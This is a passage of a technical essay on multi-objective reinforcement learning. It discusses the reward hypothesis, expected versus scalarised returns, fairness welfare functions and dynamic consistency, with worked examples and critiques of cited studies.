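The general form of this view is the reward hypothesis, stated by the computer scientist Richard Sutton in 2004, that every goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected total of one reward signal. In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver and colleagues made the related argument that maximizing a scalar reward is enough to drive most behaviour in natural and artificial intelligence. A group led by Peter Vamplew replied in "Scalar reward is not enough" (2022) that it is not enough for developing artificial general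 intelligence and aligning it with human aims. This account of the exchange follows the summary by Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*.

Whether a single reward can produce a very capable agent is partly a different question from whether it can express what its designers want, since it might do the first and not the second. Only the second question matters for objective weights.

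The mining example shows why a single reward function often works. The weights change daily because mineral prices do, but if the state includes the prices, the same formula for the day's revenue can serve as the reward every day.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses an action worth 0 or 1. Its designer wants a high total but heavily penalizes variance, so the agent should choose the opposite of what it first received and always end with 1. A Markovian policy can't do this because it depends only on the current state, which doesn't include the first reward. Once the state includes that reward, the designer can reward the opposite choice.

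Another argument comes from successor features, a method that predicts the totals of several features and scores them with a weighted sum. Mertens and colleagues point out that with one feature per state, any reward function is linear in the features. Each feature is 1 when the agent is in its state and 0 otherwise, and its weight is the reward for that state. In the mine, no weights on iron and copper select the mixed site, but with one feature per site, weights of 0 for the iron site, 0 for the copper site and 1 for the mixed site do.

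This makes nonlinear utility unnecessary if utility applies to each step separately. It does not cover ESR or SER in general, because the agent adds up the features before it weights them. Averaged over runs, these totals show how often the agent visits each state, which is its occupancy measure. A scalar reward always gives a linear function of the occupancy measure. In the three-action example, let p, q and r be the probabilities of Left, Middle and Right:

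- ESR is p log 9 + q log 16 + r log 9, which is linear in the probabilities.
- SER is log(9p + 4q + r) + log(p + 4q + 9r), which is not.

ESR is linear here because each feature identifies the complete outcome of a run. More detailed features do not make SER linear.

### When the reward hypothesis holds

Bowling and colleagues identify the goals for which the reward hypothesis is true. They treat a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over finite histories of observations and actions. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onward, its distribution over histories always ranks at least as high. They then state five axioms:

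1. Completeness: the goal ranks any two distributions, possibly as equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change their order.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their values by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

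The first four are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility function u whose expected value gives the ranking. The designer can then reward each step t after a history h with

u(h followed by t) − u(h),

which has the same form as the payments that turn ESR into an ordinary problem. A single reward therefore exists for every goal that satisfies these four axioms, but it may depend on the whole history.

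With the fifth axiom, the reward depends only on the current observation and action:

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The discount factor may differ from step to step. Conversely, every ranking that comes from such a reward satisfies all five axioms. Bowling and colleagues have published a version of the theorem in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

ESR can violate the fifth axiom. If utility is the product of the two returns, Middle has a utility of 16 and Right has 9, a difference of 7. After a first step that earns (2,0), Middle has 24 and Right has 27, a difference of −3, so the factor γ(t) would have to be negative.

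### Which changing weights reduce to one reward

The table shows what the state must contain, besides its usual contents, for one scalar reward to replace the changing weights.

| Why the weights change | Addition to the state |
|---|---|
| Priorities depend on the current state | None |
| A user or a market changes the weights | The current weights |
| Utility applies to each run (ESR) | The accumulated rewards and the step number |
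| Stakeholders differ in patience | One number per stakeholder |
| Stakeholders differ in beliefs | One number per stakeholder |
| Utility applies to the average (SER), and a mixture is strictly best | No record of the current run is enough |

When stakeholders differ in patience, each one's own ranking satisfies all five axioms, but a weighted sum of their values satisfies only the first four. The sum violates the fifth because one step of delay halves the value of play but reduces the value of work by only a tenth. Adding Pitis's extra number for each objective fixes this.

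If the stakeholders have different beliefs, the single reward is correct only under a weighted mixture of those beliefs, which may not match what any of them believes.

### No scalar reward singles out a mixture

Suppose policy M tosses a coin at the start of each run, then follows policy A with probability p and policy B with probability 1 − p, where p is neither 0 nor 1. Take any scalar reward, even one that depends on the whole history of the run, and let J be a policy's expected total reward. Then

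J(M) = pJ(A) + (1 − p)J(B).

If M is optimal, neither J(A) nor J(B) can exceed J(M). If J(A) were lower than J(M), the right-hand side would be less than pJ(M) + (1 − p)J(M) = J(M), a contradiction. The same holds for J(B), so J(A) = J(B) = J(M), and A and B are optimal too.

The proof extends to mixtures of more than two policies and to policies that randomize in individual states. If one of the actions such a policy sometimes takes in a state had a lower expected total than another, always taking the better one there would raise the policy's score, so all the actions it takes in that state must be equally good.

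In the three-action example, suppose a designer rewards Left with x, Middle with y and Right with z. The even mixture of Left and Right is optimal only if x = z and y is no higher. But then always choosing Left is also optimal, so this reward gives an agent no reason to prefer the mixture, even though the mixture's SER utility is log 25 and Left's is log 9.

However, Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that every deterministic, Markovian policy is optimal for some scalar reward. One such reward gives 1 for the policy's action in each state and 0 for any other action. The designer has to know the policy already to write this reward, so it doesn't help to find the policy.

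Adding a bonus for randomness can break the tie between Left and Right. Subramani and colleagues treat this approach, regularized reinforcement learning, as a separate formalism because the bonus depends on the action probabilities. But a standard entropy bonus favours even mixtures, and the best mixture may be uneven. In Space Traders, the best mixture was to teleport on 80% of outward trips and take the indirect route on the rest. With the right multiplier these two options tie, and a small entropy bonus would then make the agent choose each half the time, raising the average time from 11.2 to 15.25.

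### Whether such a goal is reasonable

SER violates independence, so a defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that it does not describe a rational goal. Under SER, Middle is better than Left, with a utility of log 16 compared with log 9. The order reverses if the agent chooses Right half the time and one of these two options the other half. Mixing Right with Middle gives an average of (2.5, 6.5) and a utility of log 16.25, while mixing Right with Left gives log 25.

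Bowling and colleagues show that goals with constraints can violate both independence and continuity. Space Traders illustrates the problem with continuity. Of three policies, the 80:20 mixture ranks first because it just meets the required success rate of 88% and is faster than the best deterministic policy, which ranks second. Teleporting on every outward trip ranks third because it breaks the requirement. By continuity, some combination of the first and third should be exactly as good as the second. But adding any amount of the third to the first brings the success rate below 88%, which makes the combination worse than the second.

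The case for independence is strongest when only one of the possible outcomes will happen. If a coin toss has already ruled out Right, it seems irrelevant that Right was possible. But when a firm processes thousands of jobs, about half will go Left and the others Right, so the value of one job to the firm depends on the others.

The defender can reply that the firm has chosen the wrong unit. If the firm cares about a year's work, the designer can treat the year as one long run and apply the utility function to the year's average. This satisfies independence, and ESR's usual additions to the state make a single reward possible. With two jobs, the agent can choose Left for one and Right for the other, which guarantees an average of (5,5).

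I find no flaw in this reply when one agent does the jobs in sequence and carries its record from each to the next. It fails when many identical copies work at the same time without communicating. The copies can balance their total only by randomizing, and no reward that depends on a single copy's run makes randomizing strictly better than not randomizing.

### What each formalism can express

Other results concern rewards defined on the original state, without added memory. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, they prove that there is a task in a finite environment that no Markovian reward can express. They assume deterministic policies and rewards, treat the discount factor as part of the environment, and compare policies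 by their value from the starting state.

One example has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. There are two ways to do this. If a fixed reward function makes both optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so taking the same action in both states is optimal too. Another example is a grid on which the agent may move in any direction as long as it never changes direction.

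Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, mostly for environments with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tested, some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. But their examples also partly support the case for a fixed reward, because if the state of the grid includes the agent's first direction, a designer can penalize moving in any other.

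Skalse and Abate's main theorem applies directly to SER. It covers any complete ranking of policies that depends only on the policies' average returns on the objectives. They prove that if some Markovian scalar reward can reproduce the entire ranking with the same states, actions, transitions, starting distribution and discount factor, then a weighted sum of the objectives' rewards can too.

A nonlinear utility function therefore passes the test only if it ranks the available policies exactly as some fixed weights would. For example, ranking policies by their worst objective passes only if the same objective is lowest or tied for lowest under every policy. Skalse and Abate require the reward to reproduce the whole ranking because training often stops short of the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. They similarly prove that, for ESR with one objective,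 a Markovian reward on the original state can express an increasing utility function of the return only if that function is linear, apart from an added constant.

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying a goal, including ESR and SER. One formalism covers another if, in every finite environment, it can express every ranking of stationary policies that the other can. They consider only stationary policies, which choose actions from the current state alone. Three of their results together place SER strictly above ESR:

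- ESR can express any ranking that comes from giving each trajectory a number and averaging. One objective is enough, because the designer can choose rewards that give every trajectory a different return, and the utility function can then assign any number to each return.
- SER can express any ranking that comes from giving each occupancy measure a number. Two stationary policies with the same occupancy measure also produce the same distribution over trajectories, so SER covers every ESR goal.
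- SER can express the goal that a certain trajectory should have a probability of at least one half, with no credit for more. ESR cannot, because if the trajectory is worth anything extra, making it more likely always raises the score.

These results allow any utility function, including discontinuous ones, and SER may need a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, which means 400 reward functions for 10 states and 4 actions. A designer with two given objectives does not have this freedom. Suppose a new action always returns (5,5). Its average return is the same as that of the even mixture of Left and Right, so SER gives them the same value, while ESR gives log 25 for the new action and log 9 for the mixture.

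The restriction to stationary policies matters even more. Suppose the mine's owner chooses between iron and copper for two days, either by tossing a coin each day or by tossing once and staying at that site. Under both plans, each site is equally likely on each day, so the occupancy measures are the same and any SER utility function gives both plans the same value. But only daily tosses can yield both minerals, which they do half the time. Once policies can use history, as good ESR policies often must, SER on the original state no longer covers ESR.

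### Whether a best policy exists

In a finite problem with one discounted reward, a single policy is best from every state. Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez (2024), in *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is not guaranteed under SER, but prove that in a finite problem with a continuous utility function, each state has a stationary policy that is best from that state.

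Without continuity, there may be no best policy. In one example, the agent chooses between returns of (1,0) and (0,1), and the utility of expected returns (x, y) is 1/|x − y|, or zero when x = y. Choosing the first action with probability 0.49 gives a utility of 50, and 0.499 gives 500, but 0.5 gives 0. Any uneven mixture can be improved by moving the probability closer to 0.5, so no policy is best, and the inability of scalar rewards to express this goal is hardly a weakness.

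Even with a smooth, strictly increasing utility function, the best policy can depend on the step from which the agent starts counting rewards. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give an example with u(x,y) = √(x² + 1) + y/20, where the first step earns (1,0) and the second offers a choice of (2,20) or (3,1). The best choice is (3,1) if the agent counts the rewards from both steps, but (2,20) if it counts only the second.

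| Rewards counted | Utility of choosing (2,20) | Utility of choosing (3,1) |
|---|---|---|
| From the first step | 4.16 | 4.17 |
| From the second step | 3.24 | 3.21 |

No single policy, even a randomized one, is best from both states. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) extends the study to ESR and gives sufficient conditions for a best policy under each criterion.

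### What a reduction costs

Even where one reward is enough in theory, the memory it requires may be impractical. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to compute a reward based on the whole history. With 10 states and 4 actions, Pitis's upper bound on the number of ten-step histories is on the order of 14¹⁰, or about 290 billion. The additions in the table are much smaller, but tracking accumulated rewards still takes a lot of computation when there are many objectives, as in the planner of Peng, Tian and Fain.

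The effect on learning is mixed. Abel and colleagues tested a scalar reward in a small grid with a goal and a fire. Their algorithm had designed the reward from two acceptable policies, and a standard learner using it quickly found one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the learner's final policy was slightly further from the acceptable ones on average. The designed reward worked well partly because the algorithm had built it from the policies the learner was meant to find.

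Keeping the utility function separate can complicate a common way to speed up learning, which is to add small extra rewards for progress. With a single additive reward, designers can do this without changing the best policy, but Vamplew and colleagues warn that this may not hold under a nonlinear utility function. The extra reward may have to become a separate objective.

The main practical advantage of separate objectives is that people can see the trade-off and change it. With one feature per state, the reward for the New York driving problem would be a list of 3,608 weights. They might produce the same routes as the designers' short rule for attentive and tired drivers, but few people could work out the rule from the list.

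A reward can also be hard to reuse. Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. The designer would then have to write a new reward each time the agent changed environments.

If the utility function is unknown or may change, the agent can learn several policies and leave the choice among them until deployment, as *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. Vamplew and colleagues describe a mining company that can continue its usual work or commit most of its workforce to a risky excavation. If the excavation fails, the company breaks its contracts, pays a penalty and loses some of its reputation. With a single reward, an engineer has to put a price on that reputation before training. Vamplew and colleagues propose training policies for many possible prices and letting the managers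 choose among the results.

Suppose the usual work earns $10 million, while the excavation has an even chance of earning $30 million or earning nothing and incurring a $4 million contract penalty. Before counting any loss of reputation from breaking the contracts, the excavation is worth $13 million on average, which is $3 million more than the usual work. Since the loss of reputation occurs half the time, the managers only have to decide whether it would cost them more or less than $6 million.

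## Whether to be fair in every run or on average

When each objective is a different user's return, choosing between ESR and SER means choosing between fairness in every run and fairness on average. Tian and colleagues illustrate this with two users and two policies. The first policy tosses a coin in each run to decide which user gets a return of 1 and which gets nothing. The second gives each user slightly less than half, say 0.49, in every run. The welfare function is Nash welfare, here the geometric mean of the two returns.

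Under SER the coin toss is better. Each user averages 0.5, so the coin toss has a welfare of 0.5, compared with 0.49 for the equal split. Under ESR its welfare is 0, because in every run one user gets nothing. Tian and colleagues choose ESR because they don't want a policy to count as fair if it is unfair in every run.

### Fair chances and fair outcomes

Economists had a similar dispute about Harsanyi's theorem, which supports adding up people's utilities with fixed weights. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that such a sum ignores whether each person had a fair chance. Segal, in *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections*, explains the objection with the example of two patients who need the same kidney, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it. The total is 1 if the doctor picks either patient and ½ + ½ = 1 if a coin decides, so by this standard picking a patient is as good as tossing a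 coin.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that the rules of rational choice, including independence, apply to social decisions as much as to private ones. If it is equally good to give the kidney to either patient, then by independence a coin toss between them is exactly as good as giving it to either one directly. After the toss, one patient has a kidney and the other doesn't, just as if there had been no toss.

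Diamond's objection also applies to ESR, even with a welfare function designed for fairness. The table compares three ways to distribute a good worth 1, using the geometric mean for both ESR and SER.

| Plan | ESR | SER | Utility at both levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it all to one person | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Toss a coin for it | 0 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| Give each person half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.68 |

ESR ranks the coin toss no higher than picking a person. SER ranks it higher, but also treats it as no worse than an equal split, although the coin toss leaves someone with nothing. A designer who wants all three plans ranked in the order shown needs nonlinear utility at both levels, as in the combined AETDICE objective. The last column takes the square root of each return, averages over runs, takes the square root again and adds the results.

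*Fairness risk preferences and independence impossibility theorems* shows that even very weak requirements to value fair chances contradict independence. In *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, Epstein and Segal (1992) give up independence and derive a variation of Harsanyi's theorem whose axioms allow a preference for fair chances. The resulting welfare function is quadratic. For example, u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂ gives 1 for handing the kidney to either patient and 1.25 for the coin toss.

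ESR keeps independence but can override a unanimous preference. In Tian and colleagues' example, each user expects 0.5 from the coin toss and only 0.49 from the split. If users care about their average returns, an agent that maximizes ESR chooses the split even though both users consider it worse.

Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe the general conflict as one between ex ante criteria, which respect unanimous preferences before anyone knows the outcome, and ex post criteria, which respect them afterwards and also require society to follow a principle of rational choice. A weighted sum satisfies both kinds of criteria if everyone uses the same probabilities, but not if beliefs differ, as Alice's and Bob's did about the cake. But a weighted sum does not account for how evenly the returns are distributed, so a designer who cares about equality has to give up either unanimity or independence.

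The conflict may be smaller in practice, because returns are often quantities such as money or deliveries, and people may dislike risk. If each user's utility is the square root of their return, the coin toss gives each an expected utility of 0.5, while the certain 0.49 gives each a utility of 0.7. Both users then prefer the split, which is also the better choice under ESR.

Whether the same people use the system in every run also matters. If two users share it for thousands of runs, the coin toss gives each of them close to half of the total. After only ten runs, there is an 11% chance that one of them has won at most twice. Taking turns would avoid this, and amounts to treating several runs as one long run and being fair within it. If every run serves two new people, "user 1" is only a position in the reward vector. Each person then gets only a fair chance of winning, and nobody receives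 the average that SER evaluates.

### Which welfare function

The designer also has to choose a welfare function. Weng's three principles are that it should treat equals equally, rise when any return rises and none falls, and rise when a better-off person gives something to a worse-off person without changing which of them is better off (the Pigou–Dalton principle).

The table applies four common functions to three pairs of returns. Generalized Gini welfare sorts the returns and gives the largest weight to the lowest. The weights here are 0.8 and 0.2.

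| Returns | Sum | Minimum | Gini | Nash (product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10,0) | 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| (6,3) | 9 | 3 | 3.6 | 18 |
| (4,4) | 8 | 4 | 4.0 | 16 |

The sum fails the Pigou–Dalton principle because a transfer leaves the total unchanged. The minimum depends only on the worst-off person, so it can stay the same when somebody else gains. Breaking ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, fixes this, but Weng points out that the resulting rule still ranks (1, 1, …, 1) above (0, 100, …, 100). Gini welfare lets the designer choose a point between the sum and the minimum. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 instead, (6,3) would have the highest Gini score.

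Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, try to settle the choice with four axioms:

- Pareto optimality: a policy scores higher than another if it gives everyone at least as much and someone more.
- Anonymity: swapping the stakeholders' labels doesn't change the score.
- Continuity: if policy B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C scores the same as B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality: the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio between what each stakeholder gets from one and from the other.

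They prove that, if every state has at least four actions, only Nash welfare and rescalings that preserve its ranking satisfy all four axioms. Gini welfare fails the last axiom, and the minimum fails the first and the last.

The last axiom makes the units irrelevant. Suppose we measure the second person's returns in units a tenth as large, so that (6,3) becomes (6,30) and (4,4) becomes (4,40). The same option still has the highest Nash welfare. The option with the highest sum changes from the first to the third, and the option with the highest minimum changes from the third to the second. Tian and colleagues observed a similar effect in a grid world where agents gathered gold, gems and swords. An agent with fixed weights neglected swords. When the experimenters raised the reward for swords to 50, it went after swords and ignored gems. An agent trained for Nash welfare collected much the same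 mix at both reward levels.

These axioms assume SER, so they can't be used to choose between ESR and SER. Mandal and Gan define what a stakeholder gets as an average over runs. Tossing a coin for the whole good gives each of two people the same average as giving each of them half every time, so every ratio is 1 and the last axiom requires the two policies to tie. Anyone who thinks the coin toss is less fair has to reject that axiom.

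The policy that maximizes Nash welfare also guarantees each of n stakeholders at least 1/n of what they would get from the policy that maximizes the minimum. The bound is tight, so with five stakeholders, someone may get only a fifth of that amount.

The apparent drawback is slower learning. For T runs of H steps, with S states, A actions and n stakeholders, Mandal and Gan bound the total regret by a multiple of nHⁿ⁺¹S√(AT) for Nash welfare and H²S√(AT) for the minimum or Gini welfare, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten steps and five stakeholders, the first bound is 50,000 times the second. They also prove that exponential growth in n is unavoidable for Nash welfare.

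Most of this gap comes from the units, however. Nash welfare is a product here, so its largest possible value is Hⁿ, or 100,000 in this example, while the minimum can't exceed 10. As a share of the largest possible welfare, the bound for Nash is n times the bound for the minimum, or five times in this example.

ESR has a different drawback, which is that it can be computationally hard to optimize. Tian and colleagues prove this using a problem in which items arrive one at a time and the agent gives each to one of several users. To maximize Nash welfare in every run, the agent has to divide whole items fairly, which is hard even to approximate. Under SER, the agent can assign an item at random, which divides it among users on average and makes the problem convex.

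### Fairness before the end of a run

A run can end with a fair outcome even if someone was treated badly for most of it. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes two plans for sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. In the first, country A receives 20,000 doses in each of the first two months, and country B receives the same in each of the last two. In the second, each country receives 10,000 doses every month. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses in total, but under the first, country B has none for two months.

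Alamdari and colleagues distinguish measures of fairness by when they apply:

- Long-term fairness considers only the end of the run.
- Periodic fairness checks at regular intervals, such as every month.
- Anytime fairness checks after every step.
- Bounded fairness checks when some condition holds, such as the delivery of another million doses.

Suppose the score at each check is the number of doses, in thousands, that the worse-off country has received so far. At the end, both plans score 40. Summed over monthly checks, the first plan scores 0 + 0 + 20 + 40 = 60 and the second 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 = 100.

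When scores are added up this way, unfairness to one country does not offset earlier unfairness to the other. If the next campaign served country B first, its monthly checks would add another 60, and the two campaigns together would still score worse than two even ones. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also allow measures that follow each stakeholder over time. One adds up how far each country is above or below the average at every check. Country A is ahead by a total of 40 in the first campaign and behind by 40 in the second, so its total over both is zero.

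All these measures score each run and then average the scores over runs. They extend expected scalarised returns (ESR), which corresponds to long-term fairness. Tossing a coin before the run to choose between policies can't give a higher average score than always using the better policy.

An agent that aims at such a measure has to remember how it has treated everyone. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory can track a measure of the stakeholders' situation if and only if two conditions hold. The measure must have finitely many possible values, and the histories that lead to each value must form a regular language, which means that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise them by reading one step at a time.

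For example, suppose a server hands out doughnuts to three children. Eight memory states are enough to track which children have had one. No finite memory can track how many each child has had in an unlimited run, because the counts can grow forever. If there are only 24 doughnuts, 2,925 memory states cover every possible set of counts. A standard algorithm can then learn a fair policy, provided that the scores from different checks are added together. If the checks are periodic, the agent also needs a counter to know when the next check is due.

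The memory multiplies the situations the agent has to learn about. FairQCM, the learning algorithm that Alamdari and colleagues propose, reduces this burden by reusing each experience, much as AETDICE copies recorded steps with different reward totals. If the agent gives child A a doughnut when the counts are (3,5,4), FairQCM also computes what would have happened at (0,2,7) or any other counts. When it uses tables instead of neural networks, FairQCM converges to the best policy under standard conditions.

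The first of two main experiments simulated a shop with five customers, each of whom was at the counter with some probability. The shop baked one doughnut per step for 100 steps, and the doughnut was wasted if the server chose an absent customer. The score at each step was the sum over customers of ln(doughnuts received so far + 1), or zero if the doughnut was wasted. FairQCM accumulated more Nash welfare than the other learning agents. One of those agents had the same memory but learned only from real experience, so comparing the two isolates the benefit of FairQCM's imagined experiences. An agent with a recurrent network, which learns what to remember, stopped wasting doughnuts sooner than the others.

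In the second experiment, a bank chose among loan applicants from two groups with different credit scores. The agent's score at each step was the negative of the difference between the two groups' loan counts, and the bank also had to make a profit of at least 10%. FairQCM again did best, and all the agents reached the profit target.

But equal numbers of loans may not be fair to the borrowers. In this simulation, repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score by 0.1 and defaulting lowers it by 0.1, so a loan lowers the score, on average, of anyone who is more likely to default than to repay. A bank that lends to more such people to keep the numbers equal can leave the weaker group worse off.

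### Making an existing policy fairer

All these agents learn to be fair during training. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, start from a finished policy π that maximizes the total reward, and adjust its choices while it runs. The method has three parts:

1. Let the policy run, with some random actions mixed in, and record each stakeholder's rewards.
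2. Train a separate network, QFair, to predict how much each action will add to Gini welfare, given the state s and the rewards so far, R. Its reward is the change in welfare at each step, as in the ESR method described earlier.
3. At run time, choose actions with probabilities proportional to π(a|s) · exp(λQ(s,R,a)), where Q is QFair's prediction.

The number λ sets the strength of the correction, and the original policy never changes. Suppose the original policy takes the fairer of two actions 10% of the time, and QFair is one point higher for that action. The probability of taking it rises to 23% with λ = 1 and to 69% with λ = 3.

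Siddique and colleagues argue that fairness requires SER, but rewarding the change in welfare at each step optimizes ESR. In the coin-toss example, with Gini weights of 0.8 and 0.2, welfare is 0.5 under SER and 0.2 under ESR.

In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, the adjusted policies kept the two populations more even than any other method did, including policies trained directly for Gini welfare. They also kept the smaller population larger than any other method did. The results were weaker in a simulation where an agent harvests four crops. Each cell in the table gives the results for the original policy, the adjusted policy and a policy trained for Gini welfare, in that order. An inequality close to 1 means one crop supplies nearly all the reward.

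| Algorithm | Total reward | Inequality | Reward from the worst crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 / 804 / 483 | 1.00 / 0.88 / 0.28 | 0.01 / 0.03 / 52.12 |
| A2C | 600 / 695 / 614 | 1.00 / 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 0.02 / 0.00 |
| DQN | 530 / 639 / 619 | 0.95 / 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.09 / 0.22 / 0.05 |

The adjustment reduced inequality every time and also raised the total reward, so the original policies can't have been the best for their own objective. But it did almost nothing for the worst crop. The only policy that helped that crop was trained for fairness from the start. PPO had a similar result in a third test, with three resources in a maze, where the worst resource earned 0.22 after the adjustment and 57.05 after fair training.

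A likely reason is that the correction can only reweight actions that the original policy already takes. QFair also learns mostly from that policy's runs, so it has little data on a crop that the policy almost never visits. In the otter simulation, each action can affect both species, which makes it easier to help the weaker one by changing a few choices.

### Three employees and a toxic task

The earlier example of three employees who share three toxic tasks comes from a study by Mertens and colleagues. The study's results seem to show that the choice between ESR and SER can determine whether someone gets hurt. A run lasts 30 days, and an employee's daily dose is the task's toxicity times (1 − skill), plus random noise. The table shows the doses without noise.

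| Employee | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (skill 0.75) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 (skill 0.60) | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 (skill 0.20) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

For a monthly dose D, each employee contributes 1/(1 + e^(0.02(D − 400))) to the utility. This is close to 1 for low doses, 0.5 at 400 units and close to 0 for high doses. Daily doses use a steeper curve of the same shape, centred on 25 units. The combined objective multiplies the average daily utility by the ESR and SER utilities for the month.

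Mertens and colleagues trained an agent for each criterion, with three random seeds. The ESR agent rotated the employees and kept everyone's monthly dose near 400. The SER agent rotated employees 1 and 2 to protect them, at the expense of employee 3, the least skilled. The agent with the combined objective gave employee 3 the most toxic task even more often. An agent that considered only daily utility mostly left people on the tasks that suited their skills. Mertens and colleagues conclude that agents need to consider several timescales at once. They give the example of a company that cares about both its average delivery time and the few customers who wait so long that they write bad reviews.

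But the reported policies are not optimal under the study's own formulas. The table compares three plans without the noise. Including it would narrow the gaps between them but not change their order.

| Plan | Average daily utility | Monthly utility (ESR or SER) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees 1, 2 and 3 always do tasks 1, 2 and 3 | 2.98 | 1.92 | 10.9 |
| Employee 3 always does task 1, employee 1 task 2 and employee 2 task 3 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 7.9 |
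| Everyone receives 400 units a month | below 3 | 1.50 | below 6.8 |

ESR and SER give each plan nearly the same score, because the daily noise largely averages out over a month. Sacrificing employee 3 scores higher than rotation under both. The ESR agent therefore rotated because its algorithm had settled on a worse plan, not because ESR does more to protect the least skilled. The combined objective favours the first plan, which its agent did not find either.

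Each criterion also had its own learning algorithm, so more seeds would not have separated the effect of the criterion from that of the algorithm. Three seeds give only weak evidence of how reliably each algorithm reaches its result. A toy problem can prove that two criteria have different best policies, and this takes no training runs if the policies are calculated directly, as in the three-action example.

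The agent sacrifices employee 3 because the welfare function flattens at high doses. Once someone is far above 400 units, further exposure barely lowers welfare, so the agent does best to concentrate the harm on one person. This violates the Pigou–Dalton principle. If the monthly utility were that of the worst-off employee instead of the sum, rotation would score about 0.5, the first plan 0.08 and the sacrifice almost zero, under both ESR and SER.

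## Whether the agent and its stakeholders will keep to the plan

Most of the plans described so far depend on what the agent will do later. For example, it may serve one stakeholder today and another tomorrow, or flip a coin to choose between them. Such a plan can fail if the agent later abandons it, if the agent changes the stakeholders' preferences, or if the stakeholders lie or leave.

### Tossing the coin again

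In the three-action example, the best policy under SER tosses a coin between Left (9,1) and Right (1,9). The average is (5,5), with a utility of log 25. Suppose the coin picks Left and the agent reconsiders before it acts. Going Left now has a utility of log 9, while tossing again has a utility of log 25, so the agent tosses again. The same happens whichever action the coin picks, so the agent never acts.

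Unequal outcomes cause a different problem. If Right returns (1,8), an even coin toss averages (5,4.5), with a utility of log 22.5. But an agent that draws Right and can switch once, with no further toss, will switch to Left, because log 9 is more than log 8. It therefore goes Left in every run, whichever way the toss lands, and its SER utility is only log 9. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, describe both problems for a person choosing between lotteries.

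An ESR agent that remembers its accumulated rewards has no reason to revise an optimal plan. The plan's score is the expected utility from each situation the agent might reach, averaged over those situations. A better continuation from any of them would raise that score, so the plan couldn't have been optimal. Without a record of past rewards, an agent that had earned (2,0) would choose Middle instead of Right.

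Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020), in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, find the same contrast when someone divides the chances of winning a prize between two people. Applying a welfare function to expected utilities leads to revisions, but averaging the welfare of the outcomes does not. The drawback of this consistency is that an ESR agent never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, even when two patients have an equal claim to a kidney.

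The standard reply on behalf of SER comes from Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. In one of Machina's examples, a mother tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets something that she can't divide. If the loser asks for another toss, she can answer that this child has already had a fair chance. On this view, past risks still count, so an agent that has drawn Left should include the half of cases in which the coin would have picked Right:

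| Choice after drawing Left | Average over both results of the first toss | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Go Left | (5,5) | log 25 |
| Toss again | (3,7) | log 21 |
| Go Right | (1,9) | log 9 |

The agent now keeps to its plan, but it has to score actions partly by outcomes that can no longer happen. Dekel and colleagues show that this conflicts with backward induction, which Bellman-based planners use to solve a problem by working back from its last step.

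Economists disagree about whether consistency requires expected utility. According to Dekel and colleagues, published results range from placing no restriction on preferences to allowing only expected utility, depending on the assumptions. Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues that consistency should concern only the contingencies a person plans for. Defined this way, consistency is compatible with non-expected utility, even for someone who ignores outcomes that can no longer happen.

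A simpler remedy is to calculate the marginal weights at the planned average and keep them fixed for the run. At (5,5) both weights are 1/5, so going Left, going Right and tossing again all score 2. The agent then gains nothing by tossing again, but it also gains nothing by following the first toss, so the designer has to add a rule requiring it to do so. The fixed weights will also be wrong if the forecast of the average was wrong.

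An agent may depart from its original plan if it plans again during a run. A trained policy that only looks up its action probabilities doesn't replan, so it doesn't have this problem. The problem also arises with other kinds of changing weights.

| What the weights depend on | The agent keeps to its plan if it | It may abandon the plan if it |
|---|---|---|
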